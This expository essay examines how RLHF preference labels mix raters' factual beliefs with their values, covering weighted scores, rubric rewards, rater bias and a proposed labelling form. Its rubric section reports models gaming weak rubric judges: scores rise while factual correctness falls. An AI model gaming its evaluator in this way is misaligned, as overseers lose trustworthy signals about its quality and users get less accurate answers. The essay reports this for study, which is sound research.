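Deciding how much accuracy matters relative to other qualities is a value judgment, but raters didn't set these weights. The researchers chose the weights that best separated good replies from bad ones on RewardBench. A similar search for a larger reward model gave helpfulness a weight of 0.3 and correctness 0.74. Suppose one reply scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness, another scores 2 and 3, and their other scores are equal. The first reply comes out 0.5 points ahead under the first set of weights, but 0.14 points behind under the larger model's weights.

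A later version, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has raters explain their overall score in writing and tick boxes for particular faults, including "unwarranted refusal". A rater can tick that box correctly only if she knows what the model was able to do, so a tick reflects both her belief about the model's abilities and her complaint about the refusal.

### Rubrics

By 2025, researchers were training models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for one particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 yes-or-no criteria for each question in medicine and science. A second model checked each reply against them, and the reward was

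reward = Σ wⱼ cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the reply meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A reply that met one of each except the optional one would get 1.7 / 2 = 0.85.

A rubric can keep facts and values apart quite neatly. "Gives the opening year as 1911" is a factual criterion, "uses fewer than 50 words" is a matter of taste, and the weights set how much each counts. But whoever writes the factual criterion has to know the year. In one test by Gunjal and colleagues, models trained with rubrics written by another model scored 35.9% on a medical benchmark when the rubric writer had seen a reference answer, and 32.0% when it had not. Models trained with rubrics written by people scored 34.8%.

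The researchers also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score, which produced the best results. This method is less useful for separating beliefs from values, because nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria.

Models can also learn to satisfy a rubric without improving. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against a fairly weak judge and had three stronger ones review its decisions. On medical questions, among the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met since the last checkpoint, the share that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. In about a third of all the errors they examined, the weak judge accepted a reply that met only some parts of a criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related fault, in which a judge still gives credit after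 researchers delete the passage that earned it.

These errors were far less common with a stronger training judge, but another problem remained. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while those without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things a reply should contain. If a rubric lists four required facts, a reply with all four and two false claims scores 1, while one with three of the facts and no errors scores 0.75. Mahmoud and colleagues found that factual correctness fell as rubric scores rose. All the judges were language models, so the comparison doesn't establish which replies people would have preferred.

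One remedy is to use rubrics only where nobody can check the answer directly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study that used answer checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, and found the combination worked better than either alone.

### When correctness and helpfulness get the same score

Splitting a label into several questions is only useful if raters answer them independently. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and overall helpfulness was 0.943, up from 0.853 in the first HelpSteer. The two scores for a reply in HelpSteer2 therefore usually differed by less than half a point on the five-point scale.

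Wang and colleagues think it rose because newer models nearly always write coherently, so accuracy is the main thing that makes one reply more helpful than another. This explanation is plausible, and if it is complete, the scores are working as intended.

But the definition of correctness also makes the two scores overlap. It includes completeness, and a reply gets 0 if everything in it is false or if it doesn't attempt the task. A wrong date for the library and an honest "I can't verify" could therefore both get 0, although only the first is false. The guidelines address one such case by telling raters to score a reply that declines for lack of internet access above one that makes up facts. This helps, but raters are then following an instruction about how much an admission is worth instead of judging it themselves, and they still have to notice that the other reply is made up.

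In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested more directly whether people can judge criteria separately. One group of raters marked whether replies contained particular kinds of error, and a different group scored overall quality. Refusals lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

The researchers then paired some replies with the wrong prompt. A recipe placed under a gardening question is less relevant but just as accurate. Yet raters marked these replies as less factual, though they had been instructed to judge each criterion separately. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of a reply and, if that impression is bad, expect the reply to contain errors.

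Assertive wording had a similar effect on judgements of fact. The researchers used hidden instructions to make models write cautiously or authoritatively. They then compared the errors raters reported with those they found themselves by carefully checking a sample. The table leaves out refusals.

| How the model wrote | Replies in which raters found factual errors | Replies in which the researchers found them |
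|---|---|---|
| Normally | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the most factual errors in cautious replies and the fewest in assertive ones, while the researchers' own check found the reverse. The researchers' figures are rough because they checked only 300 replies and knew what they were testing, but the gap between their figures and the raters' for assertive replies is too large for those limitations to explain. Giving raters a separate box for factual errors did not remove the influence of tone, because tone had already changed what they believed.

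The instructions also told these raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair of replies, which worked out to a median of more than £13 an hour, so the typical rater spent under three minutes on each pair. That left little time to check two replies for several kinds of error.

Using models as raters doesn't guarantee separate scores either. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* describes a test in which a language model assessed business models, with an added sentence saying who backed each one. Naming a famous investor or entrepreneur instead of an unknown person shifted the assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points.

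### What raters do with help in checking facts

If raters get facts wrong because checking is slow, developers can make checking part of the job. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of having people review preference data. In the simplest, raters saw only the conversation and the two replies. In the second, they also saw a language model's notes on each pair, which covered the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good reply should do. In the third, they followed a full protocol that required them to check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult other models but had to make the final decision themselves.

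| What raters had | Average reward model score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before review | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and replies only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Notes on each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol with search and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same people reviewed a different batch of data under each condition. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three batches differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided review could be chance. The gain from the full protocol is much larger than that.

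This is good evidence that raters' labels improve when they can look things up, and it suggests that output beliefs were making the labels worse. But the protocol also contained detailed rules for different kinds of task, and access to strong models may have led raters to adopt those models' opinions. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from the effect of fact-checking. A higher benchmark score also doesn't show that the labels became more faithful to the raters' own values. A developer could test this by giving raters the search results without the rules, then checking whether their choices changed only on pairs where a reply contained an error.

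### Asking for a probability

The economist Manski showed that selfish and fair-minded people may make the same offer in the ultimatum game. For cases where the facts stay uncertain, he proposed asking people for their expectations as probabilities and analysing these together with their choices. Suppose a player offers half the money. If she says that a lower offer would almost certainly be rejected, we can infer little from her offer about whether she cares about fairness. If she expects a lower offer to be accepted, she probably does care about fairness, or at least about something other than money.

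The same method works for raters. As before, let q be the chance a rater gives an answer of being true, t and f the worth to her of a true and a false answer, and a the worth of an admission. Under the Bradley–Terry model, her log-odds of choosing the answer over the admission are

q · t + (1 − q) · f − a = (f − a) + q · (t − f)

This is a straight line in q. If she states q for many questions, the developer can fit the line to her choices and work out her values. Ana values a true date at 1, a false one at −2 and an admission at 0, so her line rises from −2 at q = 0 to 1 at q = 1. When she thinks the date has a 20% chance of being right, she picks it 20% of the time. When she puts the chance at 90%, she picks it 67% of the time. Ben's choices fall on the same line, but usually further down because he trusts the chatbot less.

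The method needs honest and reasonably precise probabilities. Manski reports that people in surveys are generally willing to give probabilities and that their answers are informative, but people round, and some say 50% to mean they have no idea. Systematic errors in these probabilities distort the inferred values. Suppose Ana avoids extremes by always stating a number halfway between her real belief and 50%. The fitted line would then suggest that she values a true date at 2.5 and a false one at −3.5. A policy trained on those values would state a date whenever it had at least a 58% chance of being right, but Ana would want at least 67%.

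Developers can discourage this on questions with a known answer by paying raters for accuracy. One rule pays 1 − (1 − s)² if the answer is true and 1 − s² if it is false, where s is the probability the rater states that it is true. If she believes 70%, she earns 0.79 on average by saying 70% and 0.70 by saying 100%. Stating her real belief always gives her the highest average payment, so she has no reason to state anything else if she cares only about that average.

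### A form with three questions

A label form for separating beliefs from values could accompany the ordinary choice between two replies:

1. **How likely is it that this answer is true?** The rater gives a number from 0 to 100, or ticks a separate box if she couldn't check.
2. **What do you think the model could do when it wrote this?** For the library question, she says whether it could search the web and how many of ten similar questions it would get right.
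3. **Which reply would you prefer if both were true?** Here, that means the date is right and the model really had no way to verify it.

Ana would answer 95% to the first question and Ben would answer 40%. They would also differ on the second, but both would choose the date on the third. The developer could then see that Ana and Ben disagree about the chatbot but agree about what they want.

The second question helps explain choices that seem inconsistent. If a rater favours the admission in the third question but rejects it in the ordinary comparison, her answer to the second question can show whether she thought the chatbot could have looked up the date.

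However, the third question doesn't measure how much a rater values a false answer. A rater who finds wrong dates harmless and one who finds them intolerable could both prefer a true date to an admission. A follow-up should therefore ask each rater which reply she would prefer if the date were wrong. Ana and Ben would both switch to the admission, while someone who thinks even a wrong answer gives her a place to start would keep the date. Asking how strong each preference is would give rough estimates of t − a and f − a.

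Researchers have tried parts of this form, but no published RLHF dataset appears to combine them.

| Part of the form | Closest trial | Where raters may be unable to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is true | HelpSteer2 asked for a correctness score and for confidence in it, on a three-point scale | Specialist claims, or long replies that mix true and false statements |
| What the model can do | Vafa and colleagues asked for the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, outside preference labelling | Any case where the rater has no log and little experience of the model |
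| Preference if both are true | None in preference labelling | Replies that contradict each other |

In HelpSteer2, "Not confident/Unsure" was for cases where the rater couldn't verify key information, which makes it close to the first question. But the reward model learned to predict only the five quality scores, so a 4 for correctness counted the same whether or not the rater was sure of it. Raters had to skip questions about the assistant itself. They also had to skip coding tasks, because they lacked the expertise. The dataset therefore contains few of the cases where beliefs about a model's abilities would matter most.

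The third question doesn't work when one reply gives 1911 and the other 1923, since they can't both be right. The developer should then drop the question and check the date. Raters can also answer the question the way they think they ought to. This may have happened in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, where participants approved of refusals in principle but rated them very low. To test whether hypothetical answers can be trusted, developers could show some raters the real log and a verified date, then see whether those raters choose as they said they would.

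Answering the separate questions may also change a rater's ordinary choice. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores tracked errors more closely when raters had first checked for those errors. They therefore kept their two groups of raters separate, but the form needs a belief and a choice from the same person. Developers could measure this effect by varying the order of the questions.

The extra work costs money. Hosking and colleagues paid raters twice as much to check a pair for errors as to score its overall quality. If the full form also doubled the price of a label, using it on every tenth comparison would raise the total by 10%. Quality control can also add a lot to the cost. HelpSteer2 used an average of 3.41 raters per reply and discarded about half of all annotations.

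A rater who ticks "couldn't check" when asked whether an answer is correct can still give useful preferences. Suppose one response gives the year a library opened and another admits to not knowing it. Without knowing the year herself, the rater can say that she would prefer the first response if its year is right and the second if it is wrong. The developer can look up the year in the county archive and rely on the rater only for her preferences.
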